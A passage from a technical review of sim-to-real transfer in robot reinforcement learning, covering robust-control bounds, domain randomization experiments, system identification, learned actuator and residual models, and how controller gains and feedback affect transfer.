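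The bounds explain why the method can work, but they are too loose to certify a particular controller. With ten plants and D = 10, ignoring constant factors, the √H bound exceeds the largest possible loss for any run shorter than about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at 50 commands a second.

When parameters vary continuously, the number of plants is infinite, and the bound instead divides by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real plant. If eight parameters must all be close and the designer doubles the range of each, that probability falls by a factor of 256. The bound becomes looser, but this does not prove that the policy gets worse, and only experiments can measure how wide ranges affect performance. The bound also requires the policy's return to change smoothly between the real plant and its neighbours. Chen and colleagues construct a large set without this property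 on which the gap is of order H, the worst possible.

For hazardous equipment, the most troubling assumption is the one about reaching every state. A permanent trip violates it because the plant can't leave the tripped state. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the gap can again be of order H. In the valve example, memory helps because a wrong guess loses only one reward. If the wrong valve destroyed the plant, half of all first attempts would end the run before the policy could use what it had learned.

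### How far the guarantee holds

Grand-Clément notes that the probability of a robust policy achieving its worst-case return is at least the probability that the uncertainty set contains the real plant. Wiesemann and colleagues turn this into a statistical guarantee by using recorded data to build a set that contains the plant with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent. That confidence accounts for errors from having too little data, but not for structural mismatch or wear that begins after the recording ends.

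Rare events are a problem even for the statistics. One of Iyengar's sets contains every distribution p whose relative entropy from the observed frequencies p̂ is below a threshold:

Σ p(s′) log( p(s′) / p̂(s′) ) ≤ t

Relative entropy measures how different two distributions are, and t shrinks as the number of observations grows. The formula for t is a large-sample approximation. After one trip in 100 steps, the highest trip probability in the 95 per cent set is 3.5 per cent, whereas an exact calculation gives 5.4 per cent. If the data contain no trips, p̂ is zero for that outcome, and the left-hand side is infinite for any p that gives a trip a nonzero probability. The set then excludes every plant that can trip, so the robust policy includes no precautions against trips. Engineers who use such sets should add by hand the failures that they know to be possible.

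A larger set is more likely to contain the plant, but it makes the policy more conservative. In the trip example, the robust choice switches back to the aggressive setting if the upper limit on that setting's trip probability falls below about 1.9 per cent. More data could lower the limit that far without changing the estimated probability of 1 per cent. Twelve trips in 1,200 steps would give a limit of about 1.7 per cent, but collecting that data would mean tripping the plant twelve times. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) argues that confidence regions are larger than the guarantee requires, and uses Bayesian inference to obtain the same guarantee with better policies. The resulting policy then depends partly on the prior, most of all for failures that nobody has observed.

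The guarantee also assumes that the problem has been solved correctly, which is increasingly practical for finite numbers of states and actions. Ho and colleagues report algorithms for several s-rectangular sets that are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning. But a robot with 12 joints has 24 angles and speeds, and dividing each into ten levels gives 10²⁴ states. Neural networks avoid listing the states, but then both the minimum and the maximum are approximate. An adversary that fails to defeat a policy may have been poorly trained, so the worst return it finds is an optimistic estimate of the true worst case.

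Distributionally robust reinforcement learning uses samples to learn policies optimized for the worst case. Earlier theory usually assumed either a simulator that can start from any state or recorded data with broad coverage. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs neither and learns from one unknown environment with a total loss close to the theoretical minimum. The simulator assumption was fairly harmless for sim-to-real transfer, because a simulator can start from any state. The new result matters more for learning on the plant itself, where exploration carries risks.

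*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) tests a pessimistic form of domain randomization on two real robots. Its policies must keep an expected safety cost, such as the discounted number of collisions, within a set limit. Averaging over simulators can understate this cost on the real robot. The paper proves that the shortfall is at most proportional to the distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the states that the policy visits in simulation. Unlike total variation, this distance is small when the states differ by only a tenth of a degree.

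Computing that distance requires data from the robot, so SPiDR uses disagreement among simulators instead. At each training step, several randomized simulators predict the next state, and SPiDR adds the variance of their predictions, multiplied by a factor λ, to the safety cost. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree. On both robots, it stayed within the safety limit without any training on the hardware and performed at least as well as ordinary domain randomization, which often exceeded the limit.

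This is better evidence than a simulated test, because the robots were not in the training set. The accompanying theorem limits only the expected cost, so individual runs may exceed the budget, and it holds only if λ times the disagreement is at least as large as the real error. That condition can fail when the simulators share a fault. If none of them includes the soft-close damper on a drawer, their disagreement will not reflect the error this causes.

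## Experiments on randomizing the simulator

Engineers used domain randomization on robots several years before Chen and colleagues proved when it can work. The experiments address questions the proofs leave open: which properties to vary, how widely to vary them, and whether time on the real machine is better spent measuring it.

### The algorithm

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the simulator parameters to vary, such as masses, friction and delays, and set a range for each.
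2. At the start of each training run, draw a random value for every parameter and set the simulator to those values.
3. Run the policy in that simulator without giving it the values.
4. Adjust the policy's weights to raise its average return over all draws, then go back to step 2.

If μ stands for the drawn parameters and ρ for the distribution they come from, training maximizes

E over μ from ρ of [ J(π, μ) ]

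where J(π, μ) is the return of policy π in the simulator with parameters μ. A mass keeps its value for the whole run, because a real robot's mass does not change from moment to moment, but sensor noise gets a new draw at every step. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, gave the hidden values only to the critic, which the robot never runs.

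Setting the randomization ranges is the laborious part. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) randomized between 31 and 67 parameters for each of three robot-arm tasks. They started with educated guesses for the ranges. Then they ran a simple hand-written controller on the real arm and in simulation, and adjusted the ranges until the simulated motions varied about as much as the real ones. After training, they tested the policies on the real arm and allowed up to two more rounds of adjustment and retraining. Such a policy still counts as zero-shot, even though tests on the real arm helped set its ranges.

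Some variants let the policy infer which simulator it is in. One approach trains a second network to estimate the hidden parameters from recent states and commands, and feeds the estimate to the policy. Peng and colleagues object that the designer must then list the right parameters in advance, so they used a recurrent network, whose internal memory summarizes what has happened so far. In another variant, a separate policy first tests how the plant responds to a few moves, which would be risky on hazardous equipment.

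Automatic domain randomization, which Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, sets the simulator's parameter ranges during training. It starts from a single calibrated simulator. From time to time the program fixes one parameter at the edge of its current range, draws the others at random, and records the policy's score. It moves that edge outwards if the average of many such scores is above an upper threshold, and inwards if the average is below a lower threshold. The final ranges therefore depend on how the policy performs in simulation rather than on expectations about the real robot. For the cube, the final range for simulated gravity was 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

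### The first experiments

The method first became popular for camera images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate simple objects on a table, using only crude simulated pictures with random colours, patterns, lights, camera positions and clutter. On 480 real photographs, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on simulated ones. A robot using these estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell markedly when training used fewer than 1,000 random textures, and leaving clutter out of the training pictures raised the error in cluttered scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. However, the experiment tested perception rather than control, since ordinary planning software moved the arm.

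Peng and colleagues randomized the physics of a simulated robot arm that had to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a target. They varied 95 parameters, some very widely. The mass of each arm segment, for example, ranged from a quarter of its default value to four times that value. They did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same commands. A policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 attempts on the real arm. With randomization, a policy without memory succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts, one that received the last eight states and commands in 14 of 20, and a recurrent one in 25 of 28. The recurrent policy may not be better than the eight-step one, because chance would produce a lead that large about one time in ten if the two were equally good.

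They also retrained the recurrent policy several times, each time leaving one property out of the randomization. Success fell to 5 of 17 trials with a fixed time between commands and 3 of 12 without sensor noise, but only to 14 of 22 with fixed segment masses. The effect of timing fits the theory of stability margins, in which a small hidden delay can do more damage than a large error in gain.

### OpenAI's robot hand

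In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand. They scored it by how many target orientations it reached in a row, up to 50, before it dropped the block or ran out of time. They calibrated the simulator, then varied friction by up to 30 per cent and masses by up to 50 per cent. They also added rough models of effects the simulator lacked, including slack in the motors, delays, lost tracking markers and small random forces on the block.

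The median score was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand, where scores in ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. The team also trained policies with parts of the randomization removed. The median on the hand fell to 0 with no randomization, to 2 without varied physical parameters, and to 2 without the added effects. Removing sensor noise lowered it only to 8.5, probably because the tracking system was very precise. The team interleaved these trials so that a change in the hand would affect all the policies alike, which is good practice, but they tested only one trained policy per condition.

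Policies without memory had medians of 3 and 3.5. This comparison is weaker, because the team collected those results at different times on a hand that kept breaking. With randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a performance that took 3 years without it. Randomization also did not remove structural differences between the simulated and real hands, such as a screw hole in the real hand that sometimes caught the block.

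A year later, Akkaya and colleagues tested automatic randomization ranges on the same task, after changing both the robot hand and the simulator. Each result on the physical hand comes from 10 trials.

| Policy | Mean score in simulation | Mean score on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
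| New policy, 2018 ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, equal training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fair comparison is between the new policies with equal training time, which differed only in how their ranges were set. Automatic ranges raised the score on the hand about fivefold. The 2018 ranges had worked on the earlier hand after months of manual tuning, but nobody retuned them for the new one. The experiment therefore shows that automatic ranges beat outdated manual ones, but it is weaker evidence that they beat up-to-date ones. The best policy had wider ranges but also more computing power and months of extra training, so its score does not isolate the effect of the ranges.

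The team then trained the hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. A conventional program can work out the moves, so the difficulty lay in handling the cube. The test required 26 quarter turns, as many as the hardest positions need, and 17 flips of the whole cube. With sensors inside the cube measuring the angles of its faces, the best policy finished the sequence in 2 of 10 trials and got at least halfway in 6. With cameras alone, it never finished and got at least halfway in 2. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

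In simulation, the cube policy was slower and more likely to fail during the first few flips, and again after a sudden change in the simulated physics. This is what one would expect of a policy that uses its memory to identify the system it controls. This weakness would be a serious drawback on hazardous equipment, because the policy would be least reliable just after taking over.

### Measuring or randomizing

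Time on real equipment is scarce. Engineers can use it to measure the plant, or they can train over wide ranges of simulator parameters to cover what they have not measured. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches using a second simulated pendulum in place of the robot. Its true mass and length were 2.0 and 1.5, but training started from an assumed value of 1.0 for each.

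The researchers first applied random torques to the target pendulum for 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 short runs, called identification rollouts, and fitted the mass and length to the noisy measurements. They then trained a policy with both parameters varying by 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent around the fitted values. They repeated each of the 25 combinations ten times, for a total of 250 training runs. The return is a negative cost, so values closer to zero are better.

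Without any data, the average return was between −771 and −717 at every randomization width. With no randomization, ten rollouts raised the return by 427 points (95 per cent confidence interval 407 to 448), from −771 to −344. Further rollouts added almost nothing. With any data, the widest randomization band lowered the return by 165 to 198 points compared with no randomization, and a 20 per cent band lowered it by 18 to 35.

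A band around the assumed mass of 1.0 could not reach the true value of 2.0, which might explain why widening the band did not help when there were no data. Rizvi and Tomar therefore also trained policies on all masses and lengths from 0.3 to 3.0. This range contains the true pendulum, but the return was still only −749. Measurement also helped more than widening the range at two other noise levels and two other distances between the assumed and true values. However, wide ranges did help when there were no data and the assumed values were furthest from the truth.

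Rizvi and Tomar conclude that engineers should measure what they can and randomize over what remains uncertain. This is sensible, but the conditions of their experiment favoured measurement. Only two parameters were unknown, and both pendulums obeyed the same equations, so there was no structural mismatch. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge this limit and expect wide ranges to be more useful where such a mismatch exists. The widest ranges also included pendulums that the motor could barely control, and the policies may have needed longer training to cope with them.

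The fitted values were not very accurate either. Their average distance from the true mass and length was 1.12 before any measurement and still 0.64 after 50 rollouts. The study therefore shows how much a rough measurement helps compared with none, but provides little evidence about how much a precise one would help.

### When the simulator lacks the relevant physics

Valassakis and colleagues worked with a real arm, which always differs structurally from its simulation. They compared full randomization with a much simpler method that keeps the simulator's parameters fixed and applies random forces to the robot and objects at every time step. This method has only 7 to 13 settings to tune. On real reaching, pushing and sliding tasks, random forces worked at least as well as full randomization, and as well as recurrent policies that adapt during a run.

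Random forces push the simulated system into states it would not otherwise reach, so the policy has to learn to recover from them, even though the forces do not represent any particular error in the simulator. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2018 results, in which removing the added effects, including random forces, did as much harm as no longer varying the physical parameters. But a force is a poor substitute for a delay, as the unstable plant example showed, and one version of the method adds sensor noise and delays separately. The comparison also allowed only two rounds of adjustment, and full randomization might have come out ahead with months of tuning.

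*AdaptSim* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2023) addressed structural mismatch by choosing simulation parameters that improve the trained policy's performance, rather than those that best reproduce measurements. In one task, a robot had to push a bottle hard enough to slide to a target. In the simulator, as in an idealized model, mass has no effect on how far a bottle slides, but two real bottles of the same shape and different mass consistently travelled different distances. No single friction value could therefore match both. AdaptSim practises on many simulated target environments to learn how to shift the training parameters so that the resulting policy scores better. It then adjusts the parameters in the same way using a few trials on the real robot.

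Across three tasks, Ren and colleagues' method achieved between one and three times the final performance of methods based on system identification or on training directly in the target environment, and needed about half as much real data. The method moves the centre of the randomization without changing its width, so the result does not support wide ranges. Ren and colleagues criticize wide ranges for producing policies that are good on average but may be poor in a particular environment. Their result shows that when the simulator has the wrong physics, the parameters that best fit the measurements may not train the best policy.

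Some direct evidence supports randomizing when the target is unlike anything in training. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), policies trained on some robot hands had to control others without further training, and randomization helped most on the hands whose shapes differed most from the training hands.

### Policies that estimate what they are controlling

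The policies in the pendulum study also appear to have had no memory, so they could not identify the pendulum and had to use one compromise for the whole range. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, measured how much such a compromise can lower performance. They trained policies on simulated pendulums whose mass and length ranged from a tenth of the standard value to twice it. On new pendulums, an ordinary randomized policy scored −530 on average, and one that received the true values scored −240. The best policy that estimated the hidden properties from recent motion scored −258, which closed more than nine-tenths of the gap. The two studies used different pendulums and tests, so their scores are not comparable, but much of the performance lost with wide ranges may come from using policies that cannot adapt.

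The same team then tested the idea on a real arm that had to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target. They ran each policy five times on every combination of three table surfaces and four boxes with different contents, for 60 attempts per policy. In a harder version, the box's centre of mass also varied, both in the training simulators and among the real boxes. The percentages are averages over three training runs.

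| Policy | Real success, centre of mass fixed | Real success, centre of mass varied |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomized policy, no estimate | 69% | 32% |
| Estimator trained on the true parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Estimator trained to predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Estimator trained to raise the policy's own reward | 78% | 31% |

On the harder task, only the estimator trained to predict the next state clearly improved the hardware average, although Iannotta and colleagues write in their abstract that policies with an estimator did better in all settings. Results for the estimator trained on reward varied widely. One of its three runs never learned the task even in simulation, while its best run had the highest success rate of all, 63 per cent. With only three runs per method, the ranking could easily change. Even the most successful method's success rate on the harder task fell from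 78 per cent in simulation to 48 per cent on the arm, so estimating the hidden properties did not close the reality gap.

### A simulated target or a single robot

When the target is a simulator, researchers know its true parameters and can repeat the experiment hundreds of times. This let Rizvi and Tomar separate the effect of measurement from that of width, which would hardly be possible if they had to test 250 policies on a robot hand that often breaks. But a simulated target differs from the training simulator only in ways that someone chose, and it can rank policies wrongly. In the comparison with equal training time, the policy with the 2018 ranges scored slightly higher in simulation, 42.5 against 40.5, although it did far worse on the hand. The simulated test favored that policy because it drew its parameters from the same ranges the policy had trained on. In both versions of the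 box-pushing task, however, the method with the highest average return in simulation also had the highest on the arm.

Researchers could make simulated targets more informative by giving them physics that the training simulator lacks, such as gear slack or a delay. This would test whether wide randomization ranges or random forces protect against a known kind of structural mismatch, but not whether they protect against unanticipated kinds.

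A test on a real robot includes all of the physics, but it covers only one machine in a particular condition. Ten trials on one robot hand show how a policy performs with different positions of the block, but they provide little evidence about its performance on other hands of the same model.

The 2018 policy's mean score on the hand had dropped from 18.8 to 4.0 by 2019, although its weights had not changed. In the meantime the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and upgraded the parts that keep the tendons tight, mostly to make the hand more reliable. Akkaya and colleagues presume that changes to the set-up caused the drop. Maintenance on a chiller or a reactor makes similar changes, so an operator would need to retest even an unchanged policy after such work.

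## Experiments on making the simulator more accurate

Engineers can try to remove a simulator's errors instead of training a policy to tolerate them. They can use measurements of the real system to set the parameters of an existing simulator, or to train a neural network that replaces or corrects part of it. In Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum study, even rough measurements helped more than wide parameter ranges. Greater accuracy often helps a great deal, but in several experiments policies transferred well from crude simulators or badly from accurate ones.

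### System identification

System identification has four steps. An engineer excites the plant with commands chosen to reveal its behaviour, records the commands and responses, searches for the parameter values with which the simulator best reproduces the record, and checks the result on recordings left out of the search. If xₜ is the measured state at step t and x̂ₜ(θ) is the state that the simulator predicts with parameters θ, the usual least-squares objective is

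θ* = arg min over θ of Σₜ ‖ xₜ − x̂ₜ(θ) ‖²

The motions recorded for fitting the simulator have to resemble those the policy will later produce, because fitting cannot determine a parameter that had no effect on the recorded motion. The engineer also has to choose how far ahead the simulator predicts before it restarts from a measured state, since small one-step errors can add up over a long replay. The final check is best done on whole runs that were held out from fitting. Neighbouring moments of one run are nearly identical, so a simulator will do well on scattered held-out moments even if it has learned nothing general.

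Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, went through these steps for a soft robotic fish, whose single motor bends a flexible tail through a pair of tendons. To find the tail's stiffness, they drove it back and forth in air at four frequencies and compared the motor's torque with its angle. The part of the torque in step with the angle, per radian of movement, is

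k − Iω²

where k is the stiffness, I the inertia and ω the frequency in radians per second. Plotted against ω², this is a straight line whose intercept gives the stiffness and whose slope gives the inertia. Friction acts in step with the velocity instead, so it does not distort the estimate. The stiffness came out at 0.98 newton-metres per radian, nearly four times the 0.26 of the idealized model.

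To estimate the forces of the water, the team then replayed recorded motor positions in the simulator and adjusted 15 fluid coefficients until the simulated fish swam like the real one. The replay bypassed the simulated motor, so errors in the motor model could not affect the fluid coefficients.

### Parameters that the data cannot separate

The team could not have separated stiffness from inertia with only one drive frequency, because the record would depend only on k − Iω². Suppose the tail has a stiffness of 0.98 newton-metres per radian and an inertia of 0.005 kg·m². Driving it at one cycle a second then takes a torque of 0.78 newton-metres per radian. A simulated tail with a stiffness of 0.78 and no inertia fits this perfectly, but at two cycles a second it still needs 0.78, while the real tail needs 0.19. More recordings at one cycle a second would not help, and a held-out run at that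 frequency would not reveal the error. Engineers call such parameters unidentifiable from the data.

The simulated tail has five hinges, each with its own stiffness, but the measurement at the motor gives only one combined value, which infinitely many sets of hinge stiffnesses would produce. Maloney and colleagues therefore calculated the ratios between the hinge stiffnesses from the tail's shape and used the measurement only to set the overall scale.

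When an early fit was allowed to adjust the fish's mass distribution as well as the fluid coefficients, some combinations made the simulated fish swim backwards during a forward stroke. Taking the masses from the design drawings solved this problem. The final coefficients are still not real physical properties. The simulator does not model the wake, so the fit inflates the coefficients to make up for the missing vortices, and the fitted angular drag of the fin is more than 20 times that of the head. A simulator fitted this way can reproduce motions similar to the recorded ones, but there is little reason to trust it on different ones.

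### Learned actuator models

Some parts of a machine are too complicated to model with a practical set of equations. The four-legged robot ANYmal has 12 joints, each driven by an actuator in which a motor acts through a spring. The actuator also has its own control program and several sources of delay, and an earlier analytical model of it had nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, kept the standard equations for the robot's rigid body and replaced the actuator equations with a small neural network. The network predicts the torque at a joint from the joint's velocity and its distance from the commanded position, both now and at two moments in the past 0.02 seconds.

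The training data took less than four minutes to collect. The robot moved its feet in sine waves at 1 to 25 cycles per second while a person pushed it. When the recordings covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally even during training.

On held-out data, the network's average torque error was 0.74 newton-metres, against 3.55 for an ideal-actuator model that assumes any torque is delivered instantly. On data recorded while trained policies controlled the robot, the error rose to 0.97 for the network and 5.74 for the ideal model. This second test is more relevant because it covers the motions the policies make.

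A policy trained with the network walked on the real robot without further training. Its average speed error was 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.23 for the best existing controller. Another policy raised the robot's speed record from 1.2 to 1.5 metres per second. The team then trained policies in the same way with the ideal actuator, and with an analytical model tuned for more than a week. With both kinds of policy, the robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing a step, probably because the models misrepresented the delays. Only the actuator model differed in this comparison, which is strong evidence that it mattered.

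The ANYmal policies kept working for more than three months, during which the team added about 2 kilograms to the robot and fitted a drive with a spring three times stiffer. OpenAI's hand policy did far worse after changes to its hand, so tolerance to such changes evidently varies a lot between systems. The ANYmal policies had trained on 30 versions of the robot with varied masses and dimensions, which may have helped.

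The method needs torque sensors, which many machines lack. Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, removed this requirement for an arm whose four joints are pulled by air-filled artificial muscles. Their network also predicts torques, but they train it by feeding each torque into the arm's equations of motion and comparing the resulting joint position with the recorded one. The position error after one time step Δt is

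q − q̂ = Δt² M⁻¹ (τ − τ̂)

where τ − τ̂ is the torque error and M is the matrix that describes the arm's inertia. Torque errors of the same size can therefore cause quite different position errors, and training on position penalizes those that move the arm most.

This network learned from 1.4 hours of recordings to predict the arm's motion much more accurately than a physical model with 37 identified parameters. Its error after one second of replay was 32 per cent lower than that of the same network trained on calculated torques. In table tennis, the policy trained with this network returned 96 of 100 balls, compared with 75 for the policy trained with the calculated-torque network. Policies trained with the two networks did about equally well at reaching a target and at catching a ball on a string in a cup. Small differences mean little because the confidence intervals cover variation between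 trials but not between training runs.

The remaining failures in the cup task, in which the string wrapped around the arm or the ball bounced out of the cup, had little to do with the muscles. The simulated string passed through the arm, so the policy had never had to unwind it, and the team had not carefully matched the simulated bounce to the real one. Improving one part of a simulator leaves the errors in the other parts, which may then cause most of the failures.

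The muscle model also goes out of date as tendons stretch and printed parts deform, so the team has to collect new data and retrain the network periodically.

### Learned corrections to a whole simulator

A residual model adds a learned correction to an existing simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish corrections to the simulator's outputs (the states it predicts) from corrections to its inputs (the commands it receives). A residual policy corrects a controller rather than the simulator.

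Standard aerodynamic models omit some of the forces on fast drones, which makes these drones good candidates for real-world corrections. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues combined training in simulation with data collected in the physical world in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Their drone, Swift, won several races against each of three human champions. Racing is a demanding test because the drone flies at its physical limits and has to estimate its speed and position from onboard sensors. But the victories do not show how much the real data contributed.

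*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared several simulator corrections on a simulated humanoid robot that imitated human movements. The paper's own method corrects the commands. A program puts the simulated robot into a recorded state, adds a correction to the recorded command, and rewards the correction if the next simulated state matches the recorded one. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, the learned correction weakens the simulated leg commands. The team then freezes the correction, continues training the policy in the corrected simulator, and runs the policy on the robot without the correction.

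Most of the comparison used a second simulator in place of the real robot. The results below come from IsaacSim, one of two simulators the team used this way. The replay column gives the average joint error after one second of replaying recorded commands, and the other columns give results for policies on the hardest movements. Joint errors are measured relative to the robot's trunk.

| Correction | Joint error in replay | Joint error under the policy | Whole-body position error under the policy | Success |
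|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 mm | 51.6 mm | 148 mm | 100% |
| System identification | 41.5 mm | 58.4 mm | 165 mm | 100% |
| Residual model of states | 21.5 mm | 60.2 mm | 137 mm | 67% |
| Residual model of commands | 22.9 mm | 56.5 mm | 129 mm | 100% |

The residual model of states halved the joint error in replay, but policies trained with it failed on a third of the hardest movements, while policies trained without any correction succeeded on all of them. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, with errors that grow from step to step. A likely reason is that this model changes the predicted state directly, so in unfamiliar situations it can produce motion that no force could cause, whereas a command correction still passes through the simulator's physics. The command correction did not beat the uncorrected simulator on every measure, but its advantage was clearer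 in Genesis, the other stand-in simulator, where it reduced the whole-body position error from 175 to 129 millimetres.

Within the team's own method, too, training the correction on 1.5-second stretches gave the lowest replay error, but training it on 1.0-second stretches gave the best policy. Ten times as much data reduced the policy's error by only 0.65 per cent.

The hardware test was much smaller. A correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded movements, and two robots broke during data collection. The team therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings. The position error fell from 61 to 50 millimetres on a kick and from 159 to 112 millimetres on a balancing movement not in the recordings. The team compared these results only with the policy before its extra training, so the test does not show whether the command correction would beat system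 identification on a real robot.

### Cruder simulators that transferred

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) used two simulators and three kinds of legged robot to test whether more detailed physics helps robots learn to navigate by sight. The extra detail did not help, but simple models of the robot's motion, built from real data, improved learning and transfer.

They give two causes. Detailed simulation is slow, so the policy gets less experience in the same computing time. The policy also overfits to the detailed physics, which is still inaccurate. Simulating every foot contact gives the learner many more wrong details to exploit, while navigation mainly requires predicting where the robot will be after a command. A simple model fitted to real motion may well predict that more accurately. Detailed simulation can be fast, however. The ANYmal simulator ran about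 a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary computer, even with its learned actuators.

The robotic fish is a more striking case, because its policy swam to targets in an outdoor pool without further training even though it had trained with a very inaccurate motor model. The simulated motor followed commands almost perfectly and without delay. After the pool tests, Maloney and colleagues fitted a model to the real motor and found that the motor was weak, slow and about 14 milliseconds late. The idealized model's error in predicting the motor's angle was 3.6 degrees, compared with 1.0 for the fitted model.

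The policy that swam in the pool probably transferred because its commands were limited. It set the frequency, size and offset of a smooth, repeating stroke, with a ceiling on the frequency. Policies that commanded the motor directly converged on a small, fast flutter, which works as well as a large, slow stroke in the simulator because thrust there depends only on the speed of the tail. However, the team had fitted the fluid model only to strokes of 1 to 4 cycles a second. In simulation, 97 per cent of the limited policy's tail motion, measured by the power in the tail's velocity, was below 4 cycles a second, compared with 44 per cent for the policy without this limit.

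The limit also made the motor errors less important. The real fish beat its tail about 1.3 times a second, and at that frequency a delay of 14 milliseconds is a phase lag of only 7 degrees, compared with 50 degrees at 10 beats a second.

The paper's title overstates the results of the pool tests. When nothing disturbed it, the fish came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 targets and within 20 centimetres of 13. It missed all four targets that lay 90 to 120 degrees from its heading, which the team attributes to its turning radius. On the real fish, the team tested neither a policy without the frequency limit nor one trained with the identified motor. The experiment therefore shows that this fish could swim without an accurate motor model, but not whether a better model would have helped it reach more targets.

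### Controller gains that hide modelling errors

Many robot policies send target positions, rather than torques, to a simple built-in controller, which pulls each joint towards its target with a stiffness gain Kp and resists its motion with a damping gain Kd. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (*Tune to Learn*, 2026) measured how these gains affect transfer on a Franka arm. For each of 49 combinations of gains, they recorded the arm following a sine wave, fitted the simulator to the recording, trained policies to reach targets, and ran them on the real arm.

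Stiff, heavily damped gains gave the lowest modelling error, less than a tenth of the error elsewhere on the grid. But when a policy controlled the arm, they gave the largest differences between simulated and real motion. In one reaching task, the average error was 0.043 with these gains and 0.010 elsewhere. Randomizing the simulator's parameters by 10 per cent did not remove this difference. These errors compare real motion with simulated motion, so an arm with a large error may still have reached its target.

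A rough calculation shows how high controller stiffness can hide a modelling error. Suppose the simulator omits 1 newton-metre of friction. With a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, the real joint stops up to 0.05 radians from the simulated one. With a stiffness of 500, it stops within 0.002 radians. The fit looks 25 times better, although the friction error is unchanged. Higher stiffness also magnifies the policy's mistakes. If the policy's target is off by 0.01 radians, the softer controller applies an unwanted torque of 0.2 newton-metres and the stiffer one applies 5.

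The usual failure was a rapid oscillation, even though the built-in controller was stable when it received smooth commands. Bronars and colleagues suggest that the policy reacts to a small unmodelled motion, the stiff controller follows that reaction forcefully, and the arm moves into states that were absent from the policy's training. The sensor data support this explanation, because with stiff, heavily damped gains, the real arm produced readings that were very unlikely in simulation.

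The identification runs could hardly have revealed the problem, because a close fit to slow motion provides little information about fast oscillations. The sine wave apparently completed one cycle every two seconds, whereas the ANYmal team had excited their actuators at up to 25 cycles a second.

The paper also contains a proof about errors in a policy's commands. If they are random and independent, with variance σ², the variance of the joint's position is

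σ² Kp / (2 Kd)

More damping helps policies that learn by copying demonstrations, as this formula predicts, but in the transfer experiments the error grew with both damping and stiffness. The formula treats the errors as unrelated to the arm's motion, while a policy that reacts to that motion can keep an oscillation going.

The share of runs in which the policy oscillated fell from 21.8 per cent at 100 commands a second to 5.0 per cent at 10. This arm is stable by itself, so with more time between commands it can settle before the policy reacts again, even though the added delay would normally make a control loop less stable.

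### What feedback corrects and what it amplifies

Feedback is the main reason why an inaccurate simulator can produce a good policy and a fairly accurate one a bad policy. At a given frequency, let L be the factor by which one pass around the simulated loop multiplies a signal, written as a complex number so that it includes the lag. If the real plant's response differs from the simulated one by a fraction ε, the response of the whole loop differs by the fraction

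ε / (1 + L(1 + ε))

For example, a controller might move a valve towards its target at a speed proportional to the error, with a gain of 10 per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, while the real valve responds 20 per cent more strongly than the simulated one. When the target moves slowly, at 0.5 radians per second, L has a size of 20 and this mismatch changes the loop's response by less than 1 per cent. At 10 radians per second, L has a size of 1, and the lag makes it partly cancel the 1 in the formula, so the same mismatch changes the response by 31 per cent. At much higher frequencies, L is close to zero, so feedback neither reduces nor increases the effect of the mismatch.

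The fish steered slowly and its camera kept showing it where the target was, so it could tolerate large errors. The team mistakenly installed the policy with different scaling from that used in training, which made its turning commands 5.3 times too small, but it still reached many targets. ANYmal has to balance through fast leg movements, so an unmodelled delay affects its control loop at the frequencies it depends on. The stiff Franka arm also failed at high frequency.

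Feedback also needs time to act. When an arm reaches for a target, the policy can keep correcting the movement until the arm arrives, which may be why the two muscle models did equally well at reaching. In table tennis, the policy can't affect the ball after it leaves the racket, and the more accurate model was clearly better. Feedback can't help much either if the policy has never learned the right response, as with the string around the arm.

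System identification normally minimizes open-loop prediction error. Large, slow movements can dominate this error, while a small lag at high frequency adds almost nothing to it. The error also leaves out the policy's reactions. Engineers can judge a simulator's accuracy better by calculating the error separately at each frequency and repeating the measurement on data from the trained policy, as Hwangbo and colleagues did.

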